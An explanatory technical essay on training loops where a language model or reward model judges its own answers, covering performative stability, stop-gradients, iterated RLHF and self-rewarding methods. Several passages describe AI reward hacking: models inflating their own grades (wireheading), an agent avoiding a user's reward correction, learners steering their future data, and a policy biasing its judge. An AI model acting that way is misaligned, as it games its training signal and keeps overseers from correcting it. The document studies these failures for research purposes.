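At $s=1$ and $b=0$, the target is always the model's current length, so every length is stable and training leaves the model where it started. With any bias, no length is stable at $s=1$, and answers grow by ten words per round indefinitely.

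Real training also has sampling error, because each round uses a limited number of answers. Gao and colleagues split the error after a round into two parts: the new sampling error, and the effect of earlier errors on the latest update. If each round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 words, the one-number loop with $s=0.9$ eventually fluctuates around its stable point with a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{1-s^2}$, about 11.5 words. At $s=1$ old errors never fade, and after 100 rounds the standard deviation is 50 words. Gao and colleagues' experiments found that confidence regions built from the latest round alone can miss the stable point much more often than their nominal confidence level implies.

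### Adding an anchor

Suppose the developers also have a fixed set of human-written answers that average 230 words, and they penalise the model for departing from that length. In general, let the anchor sit at $q+d$ and have weight $\lambda$, so that training minimises

$$\tfrac12\big(\varphi-T(\theta)\big)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\varphi-(q+d)\big)^2.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives a new error of $(se+b+\lambda d)/(1+\lambda)$ after each round. The contraction factor and the final error are

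$$\frac{s}{1+\lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^*=\frac{b+\lambda d}{1+\lambda-s}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and $d=0.3$, the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the error falls from 1.0 to about 0.42. The model settles at 242 words instead of 300, even though the anchor is off by 30 words, which is three times the judge's bias.

This modest anchor has a large effect because the final error is a weighted average of the error without an anchor, with weight $1-s$, and the anchor's error, with weight $\lambda$. At $s=0.9$ those weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so the anchor has five sixths of the total weight. If the judge did not lean at all ($s=0$), the same anchor would have only a third. When a judge mostly repeats the model's habits, outside data can therefore easily change the result, even if the data is bad. For example, an anchor at 400 words would move the stable point from 300 to 383.

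An anchor can also make a diverging loop converge. At $s=1.2$, errors grow by 20% per round without an anchor. Setting $\lambda=0.5$ lowers the per-round factor from 1.2 to 0.8, so the loop converges, though to an error of 83 words.

A KL penalty acts as an anchor of exactly this form if answer lengths follow bell curves of equal width and the reference model is fixed. If the reference is instead the current model, as in the loop of Fu and colleagues, the contraction factor becomes $(s+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, but the final error is still $b/(1-s)$. With the numbers above, the model approaches the same 300 words more slowly, with a factor of 0.93 instead of 0.9.

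### Why the highest self-score is a bad target

Chen and Huang treat the performative optimum as the goal, but in the one-number loop it is only the length that scores highest with the judge that results from it. If the score is $-\tfrac12(\varphi-T(\theta))^2$, the highest possible self-score is zero. Only the stable point at 300 words achieves this, so searching for the optimum would bring no improvement over the stable point.

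It can do harm if the judge's generosity also changes. Suppose training towards longer answers happens to make the judge slightly more lenient about everything, so that the score is

$$r_\theta(\varphi)=g\,\theta-\tfrac12\big(\varphi-T(\theta)\big)^2.$$

While the judge stays fixed, the bonus $g\theta$ is the same for every candidate, so ordinary retraining ignores it and still settles at 300 words. The performative optimum takes it into account. Setting $\varphi=\theta$ and maximising gives

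$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}=q+\frac{b}{1-s}+\frac{g}{(1-s)^2}.$$

The effect of leniency is multiplied by the square of the factor, and that square is 100 at $s=0.9$. A bonus of 0.01 points per 100 words therefore adds another 100 words of error.

| Model | Length | Self-score | True quality, $-\tfrac12(\theta-q)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best length | 200 words | 0.015 | 0 |
| Stable point | 300 words | 0.030 | −0.5 |
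| Performative optimum | 400 words | 0.035 | −2.0 |

At the optimum, the model matches the judge's target of 390 words less closely in return for a more lenient judge. Changing the sign of $g$ would reverse the effect. With $g=-0.01$, the optimum is exactly 200 words, but only because the leniency happens to cancel the bias. Developers without an outside standard could not tell these cases apart.

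*Performative Power* (2022) describes how a firm can similarly lower its prediction error by steering people towards more predictable behaviour. In a self-judging loop, the model only has to steer its own grading.

### Why ordinary training heads for the stable point

Most training methods don't search for this optimum, because they compute how the score would change if the answers changed while treating the judge as a constant. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, meaning that a quantity keeps its value but the slope is computed as if it didn't depend on the weights. In the one-number loop, the slope with a stop-gradient on the judge is $-(\theta-T(\theta))$, which is zero at the stable point. The full slope is $g-(1-s)(\theta-T(\theta))$, which includes the reward for leniency. DPO has a built-in stop-gradient because the procedure chooses the winners before the update begins.

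Treutlein and Hudson analyse the same distinction for an AI that can influence the events it forecasts. If it forecasts a probability $p$, the event happens with probability $f(p)$. A forecast with $f(p)=p$ is a fixed point, and therefore accurate. They show that training with a stop-gradient on $f(p)$ can settle only at fixed points if the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that when the forecast cannot affect the event, only an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

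A forecaster that accounts for its own influence when maximising its score can choose a forecast other than the fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores higher. This happens even when the event responds less than one-for-one to the forecast. With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired, but with three or more, no rule can guarantee this. The paper's bound on the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the fixed point contains the factor $1/(1-L)$, where $L$ is the strength of the response, much as $1/(1-s)$ appears in the one-number loop.

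A stop-gradient does not ensure that training settles at a good fixed point. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react by withdrawing money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Repeated retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any forecast above it, so whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the starting forecast.

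Each of those forecasts is true once the newspaper has published it, but a fixed point of a self-judging loop can still be wrong, because it matches only the judge's target. A stop-gradient removes the reward for leniency, but the error of $b/(1-s)$ remains.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens without this barrier. Wireheading means gaining reward by controlling how it is measured instead of doing the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer and then grade their own answers, and each update adjusted the probabilities of both the answer and the grade. In one condition the grade was the reward, so training directly favoured high grades. In another the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure.

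When Llama wrote one-sentence news summaries and was trained on its own grades, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Training on the outside measure instead gave an accuracy of about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it was not, so using it as the reward caused only some of the overconfidence. Grades were inflated much less, by about 0.20, when the task was classifying film reviews. Mistral still got 75% of simple sums right while inflating its grades. These are small models, and they could raise their reward unusually easily because the grade was part of their own output.

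Developers can also undo a stop-gradient by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a model predicts two random numbers that average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next step. Models trained with plain gradient descent did not exploit this, but adding population-based training made exploitation common. Population-based training runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. This selection favours learners whose predictions made their later data easier to predict, although no single gradient update does so.

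Choosing between training runs by self-score would have the same effect, because a developer who compared the three models in the table above would keep the one that writes 400 words. Krueger and colleagues propose moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own influence. The method worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) offers another way to keep the barrier in place. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on a separately sampled one. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the corrupted score does not count in that action's favour.

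### When a learner can influence its own reward

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask which ways of learning a reward are safe from the learner's influence. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking scores 10 under the banker's reward, and medicine scores 1 under the doctor's.

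If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, meaning that the correct reward depends only on the environment and the learner's actions can do no more than provide evidence about it. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks its own goal by choosing whom to ask. That process is riggable, because the expected reward function depends on the learner's policy.

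A riggable process can make a learner act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother takes away one point under both rewards. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the rewards of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative under every reward.

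Learners may also avoid finding out what they should do. In a small grid world where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learns not to ask them. Until it asks, the process treats both careers as equally likely, so going straight for the banker's money earns a nominal reward of 4.9. Under the correct reward it earns −0.1, while accepting the parents' answer would have earned 0.9.

Unriggable processes, in which the expected reward function does not depend on the policy, are safer but can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin flip. Before the flip, the program can choose to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead of its own. With or without this swap, its goal is a white win half the time and a black win the other half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose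 is easier than winning.

By these definitions, the one-number judge is riggable whenever $s$ is not zero, because the model's own length helps to set the target. At $s=0$ the process is uninfluenceable but the error is still $b$, so a reward that the model cannot influence can be wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use the reward that the process would have produced under some fixed policy. They compare it to telling an agent to follow the instructions people would have put in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would have contained. For a self-judging loop, the natural version is to score answers as the model would have before training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does this by using a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge.

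Freezing the judge sets $\kappa$ to zero, but it also preserves the initial judge's mistakes. In the one-number loop, a frozen judge moves a model with initial error $e_0$ to an error of $se_0+b$ and keeps it there. A model that starts at 200 words stops at 210, which is much better than the 300 it would eventually reach with a moving judge. A model that starts at 500 words stops at 480, while a moving judge would have brought it down to 300. For a model whose answers start out too long, freezing gives the better final result only if the model starts closer to the best length than the loop's stable point is.

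Agents that plan ahead may defend a mistaken reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that should collect diamonds but is at first rewarded for rocks. A user will correct the reward if the agent visits, and the agent can also alter the reward itself. An ordinary reward maximiser alters it so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward has no reason to make that change. But if it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. These results rest on several assumptions, including that the reward function directly affects only the reward. A model that uses the same weights to answer and to grade does not meet that assumption, because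 any change to its grading can also change its answers.

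## A reward model retrained on outside labels

Developers who use a separate reward model often retrain it too. In iterated RLHF, they collect preferences on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, optimise the policy against it, and repeat. The policy affects the judge by determining which answers people compare, but people still pick the winner of each pair, and the model's weights don't affect that choice. Iterated RLHF therefore shows what can go wrong when the judge changes but its labels are sound.

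### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this loop with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The reward models that learned from its choices had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could always compare its scores with the rewards the policy received from the trained reward model.

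In the first round, the gold score collapsed as training went on, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. At that distance, the trained policy typically gives its answers about $e^{200}$ times the probability that the starting policy would. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at 200 nats. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

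Wolf and colleagues varied three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round; a sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the best gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | Latest; mean or minimum of all so far; averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; mean and minimum came close to pooling at 160 million |
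| Starting policy | Last round's policy; a blend; the original policy | The original policy was the most reliable |

Pooling probably helped mainly because it provided more data. By round four, the pooled set contained 4,000 labelled comparisons, compared with 1,000 for the other two options. Sampling from all rounds while keeping the total at 1,000 did only slightly better than using the latest round alone.

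Restarting the policy from the original model each round made a larger difference. With sampled data, restarted policies improved in every round. Policies that carried on from the previous round overoptimised again in round two and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in rounds three and four. Their answers had also become less varied, which left later training little variation to learn from.

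### The reward model as the predictor

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as performative prediction, with the reward model as the predictor. Deploying a reward model with parameters $\phi$ means optimising a policy against it, and $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is the resulting distribution of prompts and answers. Restarting the policy each round fits this description well, because the data then depend only on the current reward model. If the policy continues from the previous round, the data also depend on every earlier reward model, which the basic theory does not allow for.

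The appendix then argues that the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not apply, because the map from reward models to data is generally not $\varepsilon$-sensitive. A small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy.

Without a KL penalty, a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the best policy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that this can happen whenever several answers tie for best. If ten answers tie and the policy chooses evenly among them, the smallest bonus for one of them raises its probability from 10% to 100%.

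With a penalty, the jump becomes a slope. *The Policy Cliff* proves this for a bonus that rewards varied choices, and the same proof works for a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If no answer's reward changes by more than $\delta$, at most $\delta/(2\beta)$ of the probability moves. Suppose also that changing the reward model by one unit changes no score by more than $L$, and that no two answers are more than $D$ apart. Then

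$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{LD}{2\beta},$$

or twice that if each data point holds two answers. So for a policy trained to its exact optimum, the appendix's claim is too strong: $\varepsilon$ is finite for any positive $\beta$.

It may still be far too large to be useful. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.001 higher, the best policy prefers that answer by about 22,000 to 1. If retraining reverses the gap, the preference reverses too. With $\beta=0.1$, the same reversal would only lower the answer's share from 50.25% to 49.75%. Real training probably stops well short of the optimum, which would make the policy shift less, but the appendix doesn't measure this.

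Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 cuts the bound on $\varepsilon$ a thousandfold, but a policy that moves 200 nats then loses 20 reward points instead of 0.02. The policy would stay much closer to its starting point and learn less from any reward model, good or bad. In the extreme case, it never moves, the data never change, and the loop settles at once without improving anything. A stronger penalty also wouldn't make the reward model's loss strongly convex, which the theorem requires. Gauthier and colleagues tested that condition at 81 points during the training of a small neural reward model, and it failed at every one.

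However, the theorem does not account for an advantage of outside labels. Suppose the reward model is flexible enough to match people's preferences exactly, and the policy gives every answer some probability. With enough data, the best fit is the correct reward model, whichever policy generated the answers. Retraining therefore reaches it in one round, however sharply the policy responds to the reward model. A self-judging loop has no such guarantee. With outside labels, retraining can miss the correct reward model only if there are too few informative comparisons or the reward model is too simple.

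### When comparisons leave out what matters

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how a policy can bias its judge without corrupting any labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write, on certain prompts, either good answers that mentioned "AI" or worse answers that did not. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs only the winner mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the loser did. The reward model learned to favour the word, and the share of answers containing it rose from 19% to 100%.

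They then ran five rounds with pooled data and a restarted policy, the combination that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The keyword came to dominate the answers in each of the first three rounds, spread more slowly in the fourth, and barely spread in the fifth. By then the policy that supplied the new comparisons used the word in almost every answer, so both answers in a typical new pair contained it and the pair gave no reason to prefer it. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in round five, so retraining had weakened the useful signal along with the bad one.

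Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked quality to the keyword, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. When they made the two kinds of answer equally good, the keyword did not spread.

Fresh labels are also expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) avoids collecting them by reweighting the old comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model concentrates on the kinds of answers the policy now writes. This method beat standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't help with kinds of answers that are missing from the old comparisons.

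### An accurate judge at a poor resting point

A reward model that is too simple can settle on a bad solution even if every label is true. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for a linear reward model. A smaller example with invented numbers shows the same effect.

Let $y$ be the length of the policy's answers in hundreds of words, and let their true quality be $4y-y^2$, which peaks at 4 points for 200 words. The reward model can only award a fixed number of points, $w$, per 100 words, so its score is $wy$. The policy's objective is this score minus $y^2/8$, which stands in for the KL penalty, so its best length is $y=4w$. In each round, people report the true quality of the current answers, and the developers move $w$ a tenth of the way towards $4-y$, the value that would match the report.

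| Round | Length | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 words | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 210 words | 1.10 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 265 words | 1.76 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 293 words | 2.14 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 306 words | 2.34 | 2.87 |
| Eventually | 320 words | 2.56 | 2.56 |

After the first round, quality falls while the judge becomes more accurate. At the resting point it scores the policy's answers exactly right, but it misjudges other lengths, rating 330 words above 320 when the longer answer is worse. Developers who watched only the gap between score and quality would think training was going well. Wolf and colleagues report that this gap narrowed in their experiments, but they also tracked the gold score, which rose.

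### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the reward model that best fits the labels on that policy's answers. Write $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. A leader that takes the follower's response into account maximises $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the gradient of $F$ has two parts:

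$$\nabla_\theta F\;=\;\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{standard}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering}}$$

The standard part treats the reward model as fixed. The steering part measures how a change in the policy would change the next reward model, and how much that would raise or lower the policy's reward. Ordinary iterated RLHF omits the steering part, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the reward model.

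In the length example, the standard part is zero at 320 words, so ordinary training stops there, but the steering part is not zero. Each extra 100 words would lower the matching value of $w$ by 1. Because the answers are 3.2 units long, the policy would lose reward at a rate of 3.2 points per 100 words. A leader that used both parts would shorten its answers to 178 words, with a true quality of 3.95. The penalty on length accounts for the remaining shortfall. The leader does so well because a fully retrained judge scores the policy's answers at their true quality, so anticipating the judge's scores also means anticipating true quality.

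The steering part can also be written as a correction to the reward of each answer. Gauthier and colleagues show that the foresighted leader is in effect maximising

$$\tilde r(x,y)\;=\;r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;I(x,y)\big\rangle .$$

The influence $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters would shift if the answer counted slightly more in its training data. $\bar g$ is the average slope of the reward with respect to those parameters, so the product estimates how much the shift would raise or lower the policy's reward. In the length example, the correction lowers the reward for answers that the judge overrates and raises it for those it underrates. When the policy is at 320 words, the judge would give a 330-word answer 2.64 points, but the correction reduces this to an effective reward of 2.30, close to the true quality of 2.31.

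Alignment collapse is the paper's term for what happens without this correction. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining does not bring it back. In the paper's linear case, the policy can only move along a line set by the reward model's initial weights, and it overshoots the best point on that line.

The missing steering part is only one of the causes. In a simulation with a small neural reward model, ordinary training first approached the best answer and then drifted away. Enlarging the network's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the problem, even without a steering correction. Keeping all past data, instead of only the latest 50 examples, also brought training close to the best answer, which agrees with what Wolf and colleagues found about pooling.

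### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering correction to the policy's objective. The exact correction requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for large models. They therefore use a simpler version. If the reward model learns by squared error, it is

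$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the answer's true value. This "relaxed" correction needs to know $U$. A second version, called lookahead, estimates it from the change in an answer's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, the reward model had probably been overrating the answer.

They tested both with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. The reward model, with only its final layer trainable, then learned from a comparison of that answer with a reference answer. After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

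| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed. The relaxed version had an unfair advantage because it used the labeller's values to choose among the eight answers, while ordinary training used only the reward model's scores. Lookahead is the fairer comparison, and it won only 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win. All the results come from training runs with a single random seed.

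The labels also had little to do with truth. The labeller was a frozen copy of the original Llama model, and it scored each answer by how predictable the text was under that model. An accurate correction would therefore keep the policy close to what the original model would have written. That may reduce false statements if ordinary training was making the answers worse, but the paper does not compare the trained policies with the untrained model. Some of the relaxed version's gains may also come from caution. It declined to say what percentage of the brain people use, and the instructions to Qwen penalised confident errors.

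### The same foresight with the judge's own labels

Gauthier and colleagues leave models that judge themselves to future work. In their formulas, the relaxed correction depends on $r-U$, the gap between the judge's score and the label. If a separate judge used its own current scores as labels, this gap would be zero for every answer. Retraining would then leave the judge unchanged, so the correction would vanish and foresight would have no effect.

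If the policy and the judge share weights, the steering part comes back in another form. The gradient of the self-score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(y)\big]\;=\;\text{standard part}\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big].$$

The last term raises the grades of unchanged answers. With true labels, the steering part brought the judge's errors into the calculation. Here it contains no information about the truth, and following it only makes the grading more lenient, as in the one-number loop.

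The lookahead version would fail in a similar way. A rising score suggests that the judge used to underrate an answer if the labels come from outside, but if the judge produces the labels itself, the rise may only mean that its scoring has become more lenient. If the long answer about onions went from 4.3 to 4.7 for that reason, lookahead would add a bonus, and training would make such answers even more common.

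In a simulation by Chen and Huang, the reward for each action is the probability that the policy already gives it, so the policy alone determines the reward. Ordinary retraining started from equal probabilities and never changed them, because that policy is stable. Their search for the performative optimum found policies with higher reward, which was a success for their purposes.

In a simplified version of the problem, the policy makes one choice among four answers and still receives their bonus for varied choices. Equal probabilities earn an average reward of 0.25, or 0.94 with the bonus. A policy that gives one answer 92% of the probability and splits the rest evenly earns 0.85, or 1.03 with the bonus, so a search for the optimum would favour it. The search could settle on any of the four answers, including a false one.

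## A language model that grades its own answers

When a language model grades answers using a written prompt, the prompt stays fixed during training but the weights that process it change, so the judge sensitivity $\kappa$ is generally nonzero.

The idea goes back to Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticises and revises answers using a written list of principles, and its feedback replaces many human labels. Yuan and colleagues point out that this feedback trains a separate reward model, which stays fixed while the policy learns from it. So $\kappa$ is zero during that stage. In their 2024 method, each updated model instead grades the answers for the next round.

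### Two rounds on Llama 2

Yuan and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. An earlier version of the model had written the gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. The model then went through two rounds of self-judging, with 3,964 preference pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

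| | Before self-judging | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Grade-school maths problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Hard science exam questions solved | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

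The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later models did progressively better against a baseline. But scores fell slightly on several tests with answer keys. Yuan and colleagues call these scores roughly unchanged and note that the training prompts had little to do with the skills those tests measure. They also acknowledge that longer answers may explain part of the rise in win rate.

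The judge improved although none of the new training data contained gradings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following grading instructions. But most of the judge's accuracy came from human data. The 1,630 grading examples had raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-judging added only three points. With 541 test examples, each figure has a sampling error of one to two points, so the three-point gain is weak evidence of improvement, though it suggests the judge did not quickly get worse.

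The prompt also makes a large difference. With the same weights, a prompt that adds up points for separate qualities agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time, while one that offers a choice of five overall descriptions agreed only 26.6% of the time. (Tied grades probably count as disagreements, which would explain a figure below 50%.)

This loop was not entirely closed, because two other models took part. Llama 2-Chat, which stayed fixed, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions every 200 steps to help decide when each round should stop. The human data shaped only the starting model, and the starting point's influence fades in a loop that contracts. Two rounds are too few to show where such a loop would settle. In the one-number example with a lean of 0.9, two rounds cover 19% of the distance to the stable point.

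### When winners and losers become alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the loop for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4o-mini, a model outside the loop, to score the winner and loser of each preference pair the loop produced. Over the run, the average gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

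This slows training because of how DPO works. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the difference between the two answers' implied rewards, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The first bracket only scales the update, while the second sets its direction. The two terms in the second bracket cancel if the answers are identical. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this bracket is at most $C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two answers. The factor $C$ depends on the pair and the current weights, so the bound does not show how quickly training slows.

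A halt of this kind is no evidence of quality. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt, A and B, and writes A with probability $p$. If it samples four answers, the procedure can form a useful pair only when both A and B appear, which has probability

$$1-p^4-(1-p)^4.$$

Suppose a model answers a question with A with probability $p$ and with B otherwise. Four sampled answers include both A and B 88% of the time at $p=0.5$, 34% at $p=0.9$ and 4% at $p=0.99$, whether A is true or false. If the judge prefers A, training makes A more common until almost every answer is A. A better judge would hardly help at that point, because there would rarely be a B to compare with A. A model that always writes A is performatively stable under any judge, since every pair it produces is a tie.

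In the experiment, training had slowed but not stopped by the fourth round. The win rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth, although scores on two other chat benchmarks peaked in round three. Accuracy on tests with answer keys also improved modestly from the start of self-judging to the end of round four, rising from 53.0% to 55.0% on grade-school maths and from 50.5% to 51.8% on TruthfulQA.

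To keep winning and losing answers distinct, Wang and colleagues use the worst answer from the model before self-judging as the loser if it scores lower than the current model's worst. They also train a temporary next version of the model and use its best answer as the winner if it scores higher. With a similar computing budget, this raised the win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-judging. Most of the gain came from the old answers, which alone gave a win rate of 29.1% over four rounds.

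The old answers are an unusual anchor because training pushes the model away from them, whereas the anchor in the one-number example pulled the model towards fixed data. The current model still does all the scoring, so the old answers provide a contrast for training but do not correct the model's judgments.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's own grading with AutoJ, a separate judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ gave results similar to self-judging, and the 13-billion version gave clearly better ones. Self-judging raised the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 12.8% to 32.9%, but it raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only from 2.9% to 3.4%. Fu and colleagues prove that a poor starting model matters less with each round, but their theorem does not cover judging prompts.

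### Two ways to judge, and the effect of length

A model trained with DPO can judge answers through a grading prompt or through the reward implied by its probabilities. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two methods over three rounds of self-judging with Mistral 7B. The two methods disagreed about which answer was better in 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected if each chose at random.

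Part of this comparison helps show how much the judge changes between rounds. For pairs from the previous round, the implied reward mostly reproduces the previous model's verdicts, because DPO has just trained the model on them. Zhou and colleagues therefore interpret the disagreement on those pairs as mainly between the current judge and the previous one. Random error is a likelier explanation for this disagreement than training. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, this model's grading prompt was right only about half the time, and a judge that guesses disagrees with any other judge half the time. If training had caused all of the disagreement, the judge sensitivity would be very high.

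The instruction-tuned version of Mistral was a better judge, with about 60% accuracy. Its win rate rose in every round, but most of the later gains came from longer answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

| Mistral 7B Instruct | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
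| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Answer length, in characters | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The model scored best on the adjusted measure after round 1, and two more rounds of training removed most of that gain. Developers relying on the unadjusted win rate would have continued training.

In the one-number example, the change in length shrinks by the same factor each round. Wang and colleagues' Llama 3.1 run somewhat resembles this, with answers growing by 243 characters in the first round, then 222, 76 and 17. In the Mistral Instruct run they grew by 367, 530 and 425, with no clear sign of settling. Llama 2's answers grew by 460 characters and then by 1,000, though the second round also used more training pairs. Similar recipes can lead to different behaviour, and a few rounds may not be enough to tell whether the length will settle.

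Zhou and colleagues then trained the two ways of judging to agree, and used only pairs on which they did. They also averaged over several grading prompts and penalised length. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 22.1% to 35.0% for the Instruct model and from 10.8% to 24.9% for the other model. The 24.9% is well above the 15.9% they reached with a separate reward model, so a model's own judgments can be a good training signal under some conditions.

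Agreement between two judges is informative when their errors are independent. For example, if two independent judges are right 60% and 70% of the time, they are right in 78% of the cases where they agree. In the experiments, the verdicts that both ways of judging agreed on were more accurate than the verdicts of either alone. But training for agreement can make the errors more alike, which makes agreement less informative. This did not happen in the Instruct run, where the accuracy of the agreed verdicts rose from round to round.

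### Rules that fit any behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency as the reward. The model writes a rule for how it handles a type of request, and separately responds to a request of that type. The reward is high if the response fits the rule. Training can adjust the rules to match the responses, the responses to match the rules, or both.

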